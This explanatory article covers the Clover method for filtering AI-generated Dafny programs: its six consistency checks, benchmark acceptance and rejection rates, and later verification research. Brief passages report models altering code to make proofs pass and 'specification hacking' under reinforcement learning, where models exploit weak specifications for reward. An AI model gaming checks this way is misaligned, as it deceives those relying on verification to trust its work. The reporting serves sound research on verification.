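# Chuyue Sun's Clover experiments: how often correct code was accepted and faulty code rejected

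## The six checks and the textbook programs they were tested on

Clover, short for Closed-Loop Verifiable Code Generation, is a method for filtering AI-written programs. Each program has three parts: the code, a formal specification of what the code must do, and a plain-language description. Clover accepts the program only if all three agree. Chuyue Sun, Ying Sheng and Clark Barrett of Stanford University developed it with Oded Padon of VMware Research and first described it in October 2023. They tested it with GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, on their own set of 60 small programs. Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct programs and none of the deliberately altered ones.

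People mostly check AI-written code by reading it, which limits how much they can safely generate. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. An alternative to reading the code is formal verification, which proves mathematically that it meets its specification. Software can now find many of these proofs without help, but writing the specification still takes an expert, and a proof is only as good as its specification. According to the official tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, verification proves that code matches its specifications, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

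That assumption can fail even when people write the specifications. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that plants faults in Dafny code and flags faulty versions that still pass the verifier, which suggests that the specification is too weak. Its developers ran it on 794 real-world programs, examined some of the undetected faults by hand and found five weak specifications. The risk is greater when a language model writes both the code and the specification, because nobody has checked either. For example, a model could specify only that a sorting method returns an array, and almost any code would then pass the verifier.

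Clover checks whether a program's code, specification and description agree, as an easier substitute for checking whether the program is correct. If all three omit the same edge case, they still agree, and Clover cannot detect the error.

### One program in three parts

Sun and colleagues explain the method through a Dafny method called maxArray, which finds the largest number in an array (a numbered list of values). In paraphrase it looks like this:

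```
DOCSTRING       find the largest element of an integer array

PRECONDITION    the array a has at least one element
POSTCONDITION   the result m equals some element of a
POSTCONDITION   m is at least as large as every element of a

CODE            m := a[0];  i := 1
                while i < length of a
                    INVARIANT  i is between 0 and the length of a;
                               m is the largest of the first i elements
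                    m := the larger of m and a[i]
                    i := i + 1
```

The docstring describes the method in plain language, and Dafny ignores it. The annotations are the formal specification. A precondition states what must hold before the method runs, and a postcondition states what must hold afterwards. Both postconditions of maxArray are necessary. A method that always returned the first element would satisfy the specification if m didn't have to be at least as large as every element. If m didn't have to occur in the array, a method could return a number larger than every element.

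The loop invariant is a statement that holds on every pass of the loop. Dafny needs it because it cannot run the loop on every possible array and must reason by induction. Before the first pass, m is the first element, so it is the largest seen so far. If m is the largest of the first i elements before a pass, it is the largest of the first i + 1 after that pass. When the loop stops, i equals the length of the array, so the invariant implies the two postconditions.

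### The checks

The three parts form three pairs, and Clover checks each pair in both directions. Five of the six checks are reconstruction checks, in which GPT-4 rebuilds one part from another and Clover compares the result with the original. The sixth, anno-sound, is ordinary verification.

| Check | GPT-4 starts from | GPT-4 rebuilds | Basis for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | (not used) | nothing | Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations |
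| anno-complete | annotations | code | same outputs on five test inputs |
| doc2anno | docstring | annotations | Dafny proves that old and new are equivalent |
| anno2doc | annotations | docstring | GPT-4 answers yes or no |
| doc2code | docstring | code | same outputs on five test inputs |
| code2doc | code | docstring | GPT-4 answers yes or no |

For anno-sound, Dafny's verifier runs on all of maxArray and finds a proof. This check is exact, but it can't detect a specification that is too weak. maxArray would still verify if either postcondition were deleted.

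Anno-complete is meant to catch such gaps. GPT-4 receives the annotations and the method's signature, which lists its inputs and outputs, and writes new code from them. The name maxArray is replaced by "foo" because it gives away what the method does. If the annotations leave something out, GPT-4 can reproduce the original behaviour only by guessing. For maxArray, it produced working code on its first try, with a loop that starts at position 0 instead of position 1. Clover then compared the outputs of the old and new code on five stored inputs.

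Comparing programs on five inputs is only a spot check. For maxArray, the inputs are the numbers 1 to 5 in rising order, −1 to −5 in falling order, three zeros, the pair 5 and 10, and the single number 99. The largest value is always first or last, so a faulty method that returned the larger of the first and last elements would match the original on all five. Sun and colleagues call the comparison imprecise but judge it good enough for programs this simple. That seems fair for maxArray, since GPT-4 has little reason to write such an odd method.

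In doc2anno, GPT-4 writes the annotations from the docstring and the signature. The prompt asks for the weakest precondition, which admits the most inputs, and the strongest postcondition, which constrains the result most tightly. Without that instruction, GPT-4 could return a specification that is true but looser than the original. Equivalent annotations can also be written differently. For maxArray, GPT-4 required a length greater than 0 where the original requires at least 1, and it swapped the sides of one inequality. Clover therefore checks equivalence by giving Dafny a lemma (a small theorem) to prove, which states that the old preconditions hold exactly when the new ones do, and likewise for the postconditions. A proof guarantees that the two specifications are equivalent. The check fails if Dafny finds no proof, though the specifications may still be equivalent, because Dafny cannot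 prove every true statement.

Two natural-language descriptions cannot be formally proved equivalent, so anno2doc uses GPT-4 both to write docstrings and to compare them. GPT-4 first writes three docstrings from the annotations. A separate call, with no memory of the first, then decides whether a new docstring and the original describe exactly the same behaviour. The check passes if at least one of the three is accepted. For maxArray, GPT-4 wrote that the method returns the maximum value, which is at least as large as every element and is itself an element. It then accepted this longer text as equivalent to the original one-line description. Because the same model writes and compares the docstrings, separating the calls does not remove any bias that affects both steps.

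The code2doc check works in the same way, but starts from the code. Code alone may not show which inputs the method allows, so Clover inserts the preconditions as assert statements, lines declaring that a condition holds at that point. GPT-4 is also given the loop invariant, because Clover counts everything in the body of a method as code. Sun and colleagues argue that an invariant has no meaning apart from its loop, and that the preconditions and postconditions contain all the information needed to rebuild the code. Including the invariant makes code2doc easier. In maxArray, the invariant is nearly a copy of the postconditions, so GPT-4 receives much of the specification along with the code it has to describe.

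In doc2code, GPT-4 generates code from the docstring, and Clover compares it with the original code on the same five inputs as in anno-complete. If the new code fails to compile, Clover gives GPT-4 the compiler's error messages but not the verifier's, so the docstring is its only description of what the method should do.

GPT-4 gets up to three tries whenever it has to write Dafny. Clover includes the error message from a failed try in the next prompt, and compares the first version that compiles with the original. The retries are meant to fix syntax errors, which GPT-4 often made in Dafny, a language that was rare in its training data. If a version compiles but doesn't match the original, the attempt ends.

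Sun and colleagues also repeated each check as a whole, giving it k independent attempts and counting it as passed if any one succeeded. They report results for k = 1 and k = 10. The six checks need not pass in the same round. Raising k gives a correct program more chances to pass after an unlucky reconstruction, but it also gives a faulty program more chances to be accepted, so k = 10 is the harder test for faulty programs.

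### CloverBench

The popular collections of programming problems had no annotations and did not use Dafny, so the team wrote its own set, CloverBench. It holds 60 programs of the kind found in introductory textbooks, such as binary search, bubble sort and a test for palindromes. Each program is a single method with no helper functions, and comes with five test inputs and a template for proving in Dafny that two sets of annotations are equivalent. The team checked by hand that the code, annotations and docstring of every original program are correct and consistent.

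The sixty programs cover fewer than sixty different problems. They include four versions of a method called triple, five swaps of various kinds, and three linear searches, as well as a program called return_seven.

The docstring and the annotations of each program must also determine exactly one output for every input. A specification that asked for any position at which a value occurs would break this rule, since an array can contain the value twice. The reconstruction checks need the rule because they compare outputs. If a specification allowed two answers, GPT-4 could write correct code that returned a different answer from the original program, and the check would fail even though both programs were correct.

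Sun and colleagues masked the method names to make it harder for GPT-4 to guess what the code should do. They had noticed that GPT-4 could sometimes write the right code from an incomplete docstring or incomplete annotations, and that a descriptive signature often revealed the task. They wrote the programs themselves in a language with few users, so GPT-4 had probably not seen most of them in training, but it had very likely seen programs that do the same things in other languages. A method called "foo" that takes an array of integers and returns one integer reveals less than one called maxArray. The masking may not have been complete, though, because the sample input that the paper prints for doc2anno still includes the real name.

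### The altered programs

To find out whether Clover rejects faulty programs, the authors made four altered versions of each original, 240 in all. They started from the seven ways of changing one or more of the three parts, labelled C1 to C7, and kept only those that can get past Dafny's verifier. Applied to maxArray, the four surviving recipes would give programs like these:

| Category | Docstring | Annotations | Code |
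|---|---|---|---|
| Original | find the largest element | m is in the array and at least as large as every element | finds the largest |
| C1 | **find some element** | unchanged | unchanged |
| C2 | unchanged | **m is in the array** | unchanged |
| C3 | **find some element** | **m is in the array** | unchanged |
| C6 | unchanged | **m is in the array and no larger than any element** | **finds the smallest** |

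In C1, the docstring specifies too little or too much, while the code and annotations still match. C2 weakens the annotations but never strengthens them, because the original code must still satisfy them. C3 weakens both the annotations and the docstring so that they agree with each other. In C6, the code and annotations change together, so only the docstring still describes the program's original purpose.

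C4 changes the code alone, and C5 changes the code and the docstring. Both must fail anno-sound because the original annotations allow only one output for each input. Code that behaves differently violates them, and Dafny rejects it without GPT-4's help. C7 changes all three parts. The result is either nonsense, which should be easier to catch than the other categories, or a consistent program for a different task. For example, if all three parts of maxArray described the smallest element, it would be a correct minArray.

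Only the programs in category C6 have altered code. The other three categories, 180 of the 240 altered programs, pair the original, correct code with a faulty specification or description. Rejecting them is still useful, since a wrong specification can mislead anyone who relies on it later. But "rejects all incorrect programs" suggests that Clover was tested on 240 pieces of buggy code, when CloverBench has only 60.

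C3 is the oddest case because the code does what the annotations require, the annotations match the docstring, and the program would satisfy a user who wanted any element of the array. It counts as incorrect only because CloverBench requires each part to specify a single output. Clover has to detect that the code is more specific than the annotations and the docstring.

### Revisions of the paper

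The first version of the paper, from October 2023, had three altered versions of each program instead of four. The authors' blog post, Stanford AI Lab's *Clover*, still lists three incorrect variants.

Later versions of the paper use the four categories above. All 240 programs in them were built to pass Dafny, so someone who relied on the verifier alone would have accepted every one. In January 2024, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024) still reported zero tolerance for "incorrect ones" in *CLOVER*, a talk at a Dafny workshop in London. The abstract of the paper that Sun and colleagues published that July, at the first International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) in Montreal, has "adversarial incorrect ones" instead. "Adversarial" here means that they designed the programs to get past Dafny, not that they looked for programs that would fool GPT-4.

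## How many correct programs were accepted

Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct CloverBench programs (75%) with one attempt at each check, and 52 of them (87%) with ten attempts. Sun and colleagues also counted how many programs passed each check on its own:

| Check | Passed at k = 1 | Passed at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | 60 (100%) | 60 (100%) |
| anno-complete | 53 (88%) | 57 (95%) |
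| doc2anno | 51 (85%) | 53 (88%) |
| anno2doc | 60 (100%) | 60 (100%) |
| code2doc | 58 (97%) | 60 (100%) |
| doc2code | 49 (82%) | 56 (93%) |
| All six | 45 (75%) | 52 (87%) |

Every program passed anno-sound, as expected, since the team had written and checked the programs by hand. Nearly all of them also passed anno2doc and code2doc, the two checks that GPT-4 judges. GPT-4 writes English well, but Sun and colleagues also found that it judged leniently, often overlooking details that appeared in only one of the two docstrings as long as the two didn't contradict each other. The high pass rates on these checks are therefore weak evidence that the new docstrings were accurate.

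Three checks in which GPT-4 has to write Dafny (anno-complete, doc2anno and doc2code) account for 27 of the 29 failures at k = 1 and all 14 at k = 10.

### Why the joint rate is higher than 59%

A program must pass all six checks, so it is tempting to estimate the joint rate by multiplying the six separate rates. At k = 1 that gives

1.00 × 0.88 × 0.85 × 1.00 × 0.97 × 0.82 = 0.59

or about 36 programs instead of 45. The multiplication would be right if the checks were independent, meaning that a program's result on one check gave no information about its results on the others. In fact the 29 failures fell on only 15 programs, five of which failed three checks each. Sun and colleagues explain that easier programs which pass one check tend to pass the others too. The reverse is also plausible: if GPT-4 doesn't know the Dafny syntax that a program needs, it will probably struggle with both the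 code and the annotations. At k = 10 the same calculation gives 78%, again below the actual 87%.

### What ten attempts changed

Seven programs that were rejected with one attempt (k = 1) were accepted with ten. Six of them had failed doc2code at k = 1, including swap and double_quadruple. Those two tasks are easy, so GPT-4 was probably unlucky with them.

Sun and colleagues use a simple mathematical model of a single check to show why repetition helps in such cases. In their example, GPT-4 produces a correct reconstruction on 30% of its attempts, so ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A program that still fails after ten attempts probably has a more persistent problem.

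Doc2anno seems to have had more of those persistent problems. Its pass count rose by only two programs, from 51 to 53, while doc2code's rose by seven.

### The eight programs that Clover still rejected

At k = 10 there were eight false rejections:

| Program | Checks failed at k = 10 |
|---|---|
| convert_map_key | anno-complete, doc2anno, doc2code |
| online_max | anno-complete, doc2anno, doc2code |
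| update_map | doc2anno, doc2code |
| count_lessthan | anno-complete, doc2code |
| even_list | doc2anno |
| modify_2d_array | doc2anno |
| only_once | doc2anno |
| slope_search | doc2anno |

Seven of the eight rejected programs failed doc2anno, and four of those failed only that check. For these four, GPT-4 wrote matching code from both the docstring and the annotations, so it probably understood what the program should do. The difficulty was in writing the specification or in proving it equivalent to the original.

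Sun and colleagues say invalid Dafny syntax was the main cause of failure in all three checks that require GPT-4 to write Dafny. For example, Dafny 4.0.0, the version they used, can require annotations to declare which arrays a program reads or changes. On its first try, GPT-4 almost always left out the declaration for reading an array.

GPT-4 could often fix this using Dafny's error messages. In one example, it wrote annotations for a method that assigns new values to three elements of an array. The postconditions gave the right values, but the annotations did not declare that the method may modify the array. Dafny reported the problem, and GPT-4 added the missing line.

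GPT-4 also followed rules that Dafny had since dropped, such as putting a semicolon after each annotation or stating that an array is not null. Outdated syntax doesn't always cause a failure. GPT-4's annotations for maxArray have the old semicolons, and they passed.

At least one false rejection wasn't GPT-4's fault. The program only_once reports whether a given value, the key, occurs exactly once in an array. The original postcondition counts the occurrences, while GPT-4's version describes their positions. In paraphrase:

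```
ORIGINAL   the result is true exactly when
               the number of times key occurs in a is 1

GPT-4      the result is true exactly when
               a[i] = key for some position i, and
               whenever i < j and a[i] = key, a[j] is not key
```

Both conditions mean that the key occurs exactly once, but Dafny could not prove them equivalent. A person could try to help by writing out intermediate steps of the proof, but Clover leaves that part of the lemma empty, so Dafny has to find the whole proof unaided. Sun and colleagues mention that other correct annotations failed in this way but don't say how many.

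Sun and colleagues expect better language models to raise the acceptance rate. That seems right for programs rejected because of syntax errors. But a model with perfect Dafny syntax could still write the only_once specification in terms of positions, and the check would fail again. Avoiding that failure takes a stronger prover or a model that also writes the missing proof steps.

### How precise the 87% is

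Sixty programs are a small sample, so the true acceptance rate for programs of this kind could be several points higher or lower than 87%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, is about 76% to 93% for 52 of 60 and about 63% to 84% for 45 of 60. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/60).

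The more familiar formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead, and gives 78% to 95% for 52 of 60. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which is a good approximation only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian method. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

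Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 60 programs as independent. Twelve of them are near-duplicate versions of three programs (triple, swap and linear search), and Clover accepted all twelve at k = 10. Counting each group as one program would give 43 of 51 accepted, or 84%.

GPT-4's training data probably included similar programs, which may also have raised the acceptance rate. Even with the method names masked, a model may still recognise a standard algorithm from its specification. Sun and colleagues plan to add more sophisticated programs to CloverBench, partly for this reason. Clover did about as well on MBPP-DFY-50, an outside collection of Dafny programs, accepting 24 of the 27 correct ones (89%). But those programs are translations of Python exercises, so GPT-4 may have been familiar with them too.

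### Another language and another model

Sun and colleagues ran a smaller test with 41 correct programs they wrote for Verus, a verifier for a subset of the programming language Rust. Because Verus's specification syntax was very new, they started each prompt with a few examples of it. Clover accepted 32 of the 41 programs (78%) at k = 1 and 36 (88%) at k = 10.

These rates are almost the same as the Dafny ones, but the Verus set was probably easier. It contains none of the eight programs that Clover rejected in Dafny at k = 10. Thirty-six programs have the same names in both sets, and at k = 10 Clover accepted all 36 in Dafny but only 32 in Verus, even with the examples in the prompts.

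Specifications were again the main obstacle. All five programs that Clover rejected at k = 10 (binary_search, is_prime, replace, test_array and two_sum) failed doc2anno, and is_prime failed anno-complete as well. Every program passed doc2code even at k = 1, compared with 82% in Dafny. GPT-4's training data probably contained far more Rust than Dafny, which would have helped with the code but not with Verus's own syntax for specifications.

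Sun and colleagues report no altered programs for Verus, so the 88% acceptance rate can't be compared with a rejection rate. A checker that accepted every program would have scored 100% on this test.

They also replaced GPT-4 with CodeLlama-34b, an open model from Meta, and ran the checks on the same 60 correct Dafny programs. Clover accepted 2 of them. CodeLlama could often describe annotations in English, and 48 programs passed anno2doc. But only 8 passed code2doc, which asks for an English description of the code, and only 6 passed anno-complete, while doc2anno and doc2code each had 2 passes. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model could not handle Dafny code or verification.

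### Reproducing the result

In their GitHub README, Sun and colleagues tell users to expect an 87% acceptance rate on the correct CloverBench programs with gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4, as of March 2024. OpenAI released that model in November 2023, a month after the first version of the paper, so the original experiments must have used an earlier version of GPT-4.

The command in the README sets the number of trials to 50, whereas the paper reports 87% at k = 10, and the README doesn't explain the difference. If a trial is the same as an attempt, each check had 50 chances to pass instead of 10, and the rate at k = 10 could have been lower than 87%. The README also gives no rejection rate for faulty programs at this setting.

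OpenAI has since withdrawn gpt-4-1106-preview, so anyone who repeats the README's run now has to use a different model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the model's shutdown date as 26 March 2026 in one table and 23 October 2026 in another. The page lists 26 March 2026 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and a scheduled date of 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 version.

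## What later work adds

Later researchers have used the CloverBench programs to test whether language models can write proofs. Those results are not direct evidence about Clover's filter, because the models start from specifications that people have already checked. Studies that test whether a specification is complete, or how well a language model judges one, are relevant to the filter. A brief search in December 2026 found no independent rerun of Clover's rejection test and no study that used all six checks as a baseline, though either may exist.

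### Writing proofs for the same programs

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to add loop invariants and assertions to Dafny programs. One of its four test sets is a 63-program version of the Clover collection. The model received each program's code, preconditions and postconditions, and had ten attempts to make it verify. DafnyPro discards any attempt that changes the code, because models sometimes altered a program to make the proof succeed. It also deletes invariants that Dafny cannot prove, and supplies eight general proof strategies.

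On the Clover set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.43% with DafnyPro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100%. The 97.43% probably covers only the 39 programs that contain loops, because it matches 38 out of 39 but no whole number of programs out of 63.

The worked examples include two programs that Clover wrongly rejected at k = 10. For online_max, the model had added an unnecessary invariant that Dafny couldn't prove, and the program verified once DafnyPro removed the invariant. For only_once, the proof was missing one assertion about the contents of the array. Clover had failed on only_once at a different task, proving two specifications equivalent, but a model that can supply missing proof steps might help there too.

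This later work does not test Clover's filter, because the 240 altered programs in CloverBench also pass Dafny's verifier. A perfect proof-writer would therefore succeed on them too.

DafnyBench, a larger collection of 782 programs that two of Clover's developers helped to create, tests models on the same kind of task and shows how much they have improved. When it was released in June 2024, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, completed 68% of the programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models and the original prompts in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. ("Vericoding" is their word for generating verified code from a formal specification.) Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 89%, and 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

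*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) then reached 92.7%, or 725 programs, with a system that returns Dafny's error messages to the model for up to 20 attempts. The system appears as *DafnyProver* in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

| Model | Set-up | DafnyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | original test | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | original prompts | 89% |
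| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2026) | DafnyPro | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | one attempt | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | AxDafny | 92.7% |

Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, but this compares their score with DafnyPro's. Their lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is 3.5 points. Much of their score also comes from repeated feedback, since the model they used scored only 68.5% in a single attempt.

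Open models have improved too. CodeLlama could barely write Dafny in the Clover experiments. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer open models on 11 programming-contest problems. The best, Gemma 4-31B, produced verified programs for 10 of them.

Invalid Dafny syntax caused most of Clover's false rejections. A model that can get nine in ten DafnyBench programs through the verifier must know the syntax well, so it should fail fewer reconstruction checks because of syntax errors. The size of the reduction is unknown because the tasks differ. In DafnyBench, the model adds proof hints to a program that already has its code and specification, while in doc2anno it writes a whole specification from an English description.

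### Testing whether a specification is complete

Clover's anno-complete check tests for gaps in a specification using only five test inputs. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) replace this check with a proof. Dafny takes an arbitrary result, assumes only that it satisfies the specification, and tries to prove that it equals the code's result. Suppose a method returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least a. Many other numbers also satisfy that condition, so the proof fails, which reveals the gap.

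The proof covers every input, and no language model has to rebuild anything. Like Clover, it works only if the specification allows a single output for each input. It can also fail on a complete specification that Dafny can't reason about. To compare specifications with descriptions, Zeng and colleagues kept Clover's approach of translating the specification back into English and asking a model whether the result matches the original description.

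Claude 4 Sonnet, which had to write both the code and the specification, solved 75.81% of the CloverBench problems. It solved none of the 2,389 harder problems in the new collection, even with four tries at each. The 75.81% isn't comparable with Clover's 87%, because Clover was checking finished programs. But the model's failure on the new collection suggests that results on CloverBench don't reliably predict results on harder programs.

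Zeng and colleagues also reviewed the expert-written specifications in DafnySynthesis, the collection that includes MBPP-DFY-50. They credit Sun and colleagues with finding errors in 10% of them, and report errors or ambiguities in another 18%. If any of that 18% are among the 24 MBPP-DFY-50 programs that Clover accepted, Clover may have let faulty programs through without Sun and colleagues noticing. But they could all be among the programs that Clover rejected or never checked.

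The largest study of this kind, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses Verus. It had five language models write specifications and proofs for 762 tasks, using four generation systems. Verus accepted about half of the 13,716 results. In one accepted example, a method was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required the right length but didn't require the list to belong to the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed the answer [9].

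Wang and colleagues put 7,081 accepted results through three further checks. They looked for trivial specifications, tried each specification on stored test cases, and used Verus to try to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Of these results, 42.3% passed all three checks and 53.5% were flagged by at least one. For more than half of the flagged results, the only evidence was a failed proof, which does not show that the specification is wrong. The other flagged results, about 24% of all accepted results, had a trivial specification or failed a test case. Even counting only these, passing the verifier is weak evidence of a good specification, which supports Clover's use of five checks in addition to anno-sound.

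The study also gives reasons to doubt two of the methods that Clover uses for those checks:

- **Language models as judges.** A model scored each accepted specification from 0 to 1. The average was 0.93 for consistency with the code and 0.78 for consistency with the reference, although Verus could prove only 46.8% of the specifications equivalent to their references. An average score is not a pass rate, and some of the unproved specifications may be equivalent. Still, the gap fits with GPT-4's lenient judging of docstrings in the Clover experiments.
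- **Small sets of test cases.** Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions and checked whether their test cases, usually about five of each kind per task, exposed the change. The cases missed 76 of them (18%). Clover uses its five inputs differently, to compare two pieces of code, so its own miss rate could be higher or lower.

Reference specifications can also be faulty. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version. Similarly, when doc2anno finds a mismatch, either of the two specifications could be at fault.

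### How stronger models could cut both ways

A stronger model should rebuild correct programs more reliably, so Clover would accept more of them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) found that GPT-5.4, with up to 50 model calls per specification, could write verified code for 95.0% of 423 specifications in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs.

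But a model that is good at working out what a programmer meant could also help a faulty program pass. Suppose maxArray's specification no longer requires m to occur in the array, so that code returning the largest element plus one would satisfy it. A capable model would probably guess that the programmer wanted the largest element and write code that returns it. Its outputs would match the original code's, and anno-complete would pass despite the gap in the specification. Sun and colleagues had already seen GPT-4 guess correctly in this way.

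Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a model guessed the intended behaviour correctly on 10% of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct guess in ten independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In their mathematical model of a single check, Sun and colleagues assume that such guesses are rare. They define c₀ as the probability that the language model's most likely reconstruction matches the original even though the two parts are inconsistent, and they assume it is close to 0. Their upper limit on the probability of accepting an inconsistent pair is c₀ plus terms for other kinds of error, so the limit can never be lower than c₀. Better guessing would raise c₀, even if the language model became more reliable in other ways.

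The doc2anno check could still reject the weakened maxArray. Its docstring is intact, so a good model would write both postconditions from it, and Dafny could not prove them equivalent to the weaker specification. A stronger model would make this check more reliable.

The protection is weaker for the C3 programs, whose docstring and annotations are both incomplete in the same way. Those two parts agree, so doc2anno should accept them, but it rejected 30 of the 60 C3 programs even at k = 10. Some of those rejections may have come from invalid syntax or failed proofs, which a better model would avoid. Others may have occurred because GPT-4 inferred the intended behaviour from a vague docstring and wrote annotations that were too strong. To pass all six checks, a C3 program therefore needs a model that fills in the missing behaviour in anno-complete and doc2code but adds nothing to the docstring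 in doc2anno. A model that only sometimes fills in missing behaviour could meet both conditions, since it has ten attempts at each check.

The remaining obstacle for a C3 program is code2doc, in which the model describes the code and then compares the description with the incomplete docstring. A stronger model might judge more strictly and notice the missing detail, but it might also reject some correct programs over harmless differences in wording.

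Newer models don't always guess what the programmer wanted, either. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny by rewarding them for code that passed the verifier. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. Tan calls this specification hacking. Bursuc and colleagues also found trivial solutions to weak specifications when they inspected successful Dafny programs by hand.

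Such behaviour would help Clover, because a trivial solution would usually give different outputs from the original code, and anno-complete would then expose the weak specification. Clover's prompt for that check is to write code that can be verified, which can be read either way. Running a current model on the 240 altered programs would show which tendency is stronger.

### Errors that all three parts share

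Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can miss an edge case that the code, annotations and docstring all omit. For example, if all three set February's length at 28 days, every check could pass even though the program would be wrong in leap years.

Sun and colleagues reply that this should be very rare, because language models learn from human writing and so tend to share human expectations. They also say they had not seen it in their experiments. But the experiments gave it little chance to appear, because people had checked the correct programs by hand and every altered program kept at least one of its original parts. The risk is greater when one model writes all three parts from a brief request, since a single misunderstanding can then affect them all. Sun and colleagues say that Clover may eventually need further breakthroughs, human involvement, or both.

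Running time is another shared omission. Sun and colleagues designed Clover to check what a program computes, not how fast, and annotations can't easily require a particular algorithm. AxDafny produced verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy contest problems, but only 32 passed the contest's own tests after translation into Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, partly because translated Dafny code can be slow.

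Those contest tests came from outside the program being checked, so they can reveal errors that its parts share. Erfan and colleagues also added test cases from uDebug, a site for competitive programmers, to catch verified programs with trivial specifications.

### VeriStruct

Chuyue Sun's next system, *VeriStruct*, also relies on tests. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), again including Clark Barrett, presented it in April 2026 at TACAS, a conference on software verification tools. While Clover handles single methods, VeriStruct works on data-structure modules in Rust, whose functions share stored data. It takes code and unit tests from the user and adds the annotations that Verus needs.

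One of its examples is a ring buffer, a queue stored in a fixed-size array that wraps around at the end. A planning step first decides which of four kinds of annotation the module needs:

1. A mathematical view of the data. For the ring buffer, this is the sequence of stored items together with the capacity, without the details of where each item sits in the array.
2. Type invariants, which every instance must satisfy, such as that both position markers lie inside the array.
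3. Specifications for the individual functions.
4. Proof hints, including loop invariants.

At each step, a language model (OpenAI's o1 in the experiments) writes three versions, and VeriStruct keeps the one that allows Verus to verify the most functions. VeriStruct then runs up to five rounds of repairs, choosing the model's instructions based on the error message from Verus.

VeriStruct completed 10 of 11 modules and verified 128 of 129 functions, counting test functions. The one failure was in a module for the nodes of a search tree. A simpler loop, which prompted o1 for all the annotations at once and sent back any errors, completed 4 modules and verified 52 functions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed 8 modules and verified 102 functions with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

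VeriStruct checks specifications against the user's intent by having Verus prove the unit tests rather than run them, whereas Clover rebuilds one part of a program from another. For example, a test might add an item to an empty ring buffer and assert that the operation succeeded. If the specification of the adding function omits the conditions for success, Verus can't prove the assertion, and VeriStruct asks the model to strengthen the specification.

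In the Clover paper, Sun and colleagues suggested adding unit tests but warned that they give less assurance than annotations. VeriStruct's tests can expose a specification that is too weak for the behaviour they cover, but they can miss gaps elsewhere. The VeriStruct team found tests with high coverage hard and laborious to write, and used language models to help. Verus could verify 128 of the 129 functions, but that figure doesn't measure how often VeriStruct would catch a faulty specification. Clover's altered programs were designed to test that kind of detection.
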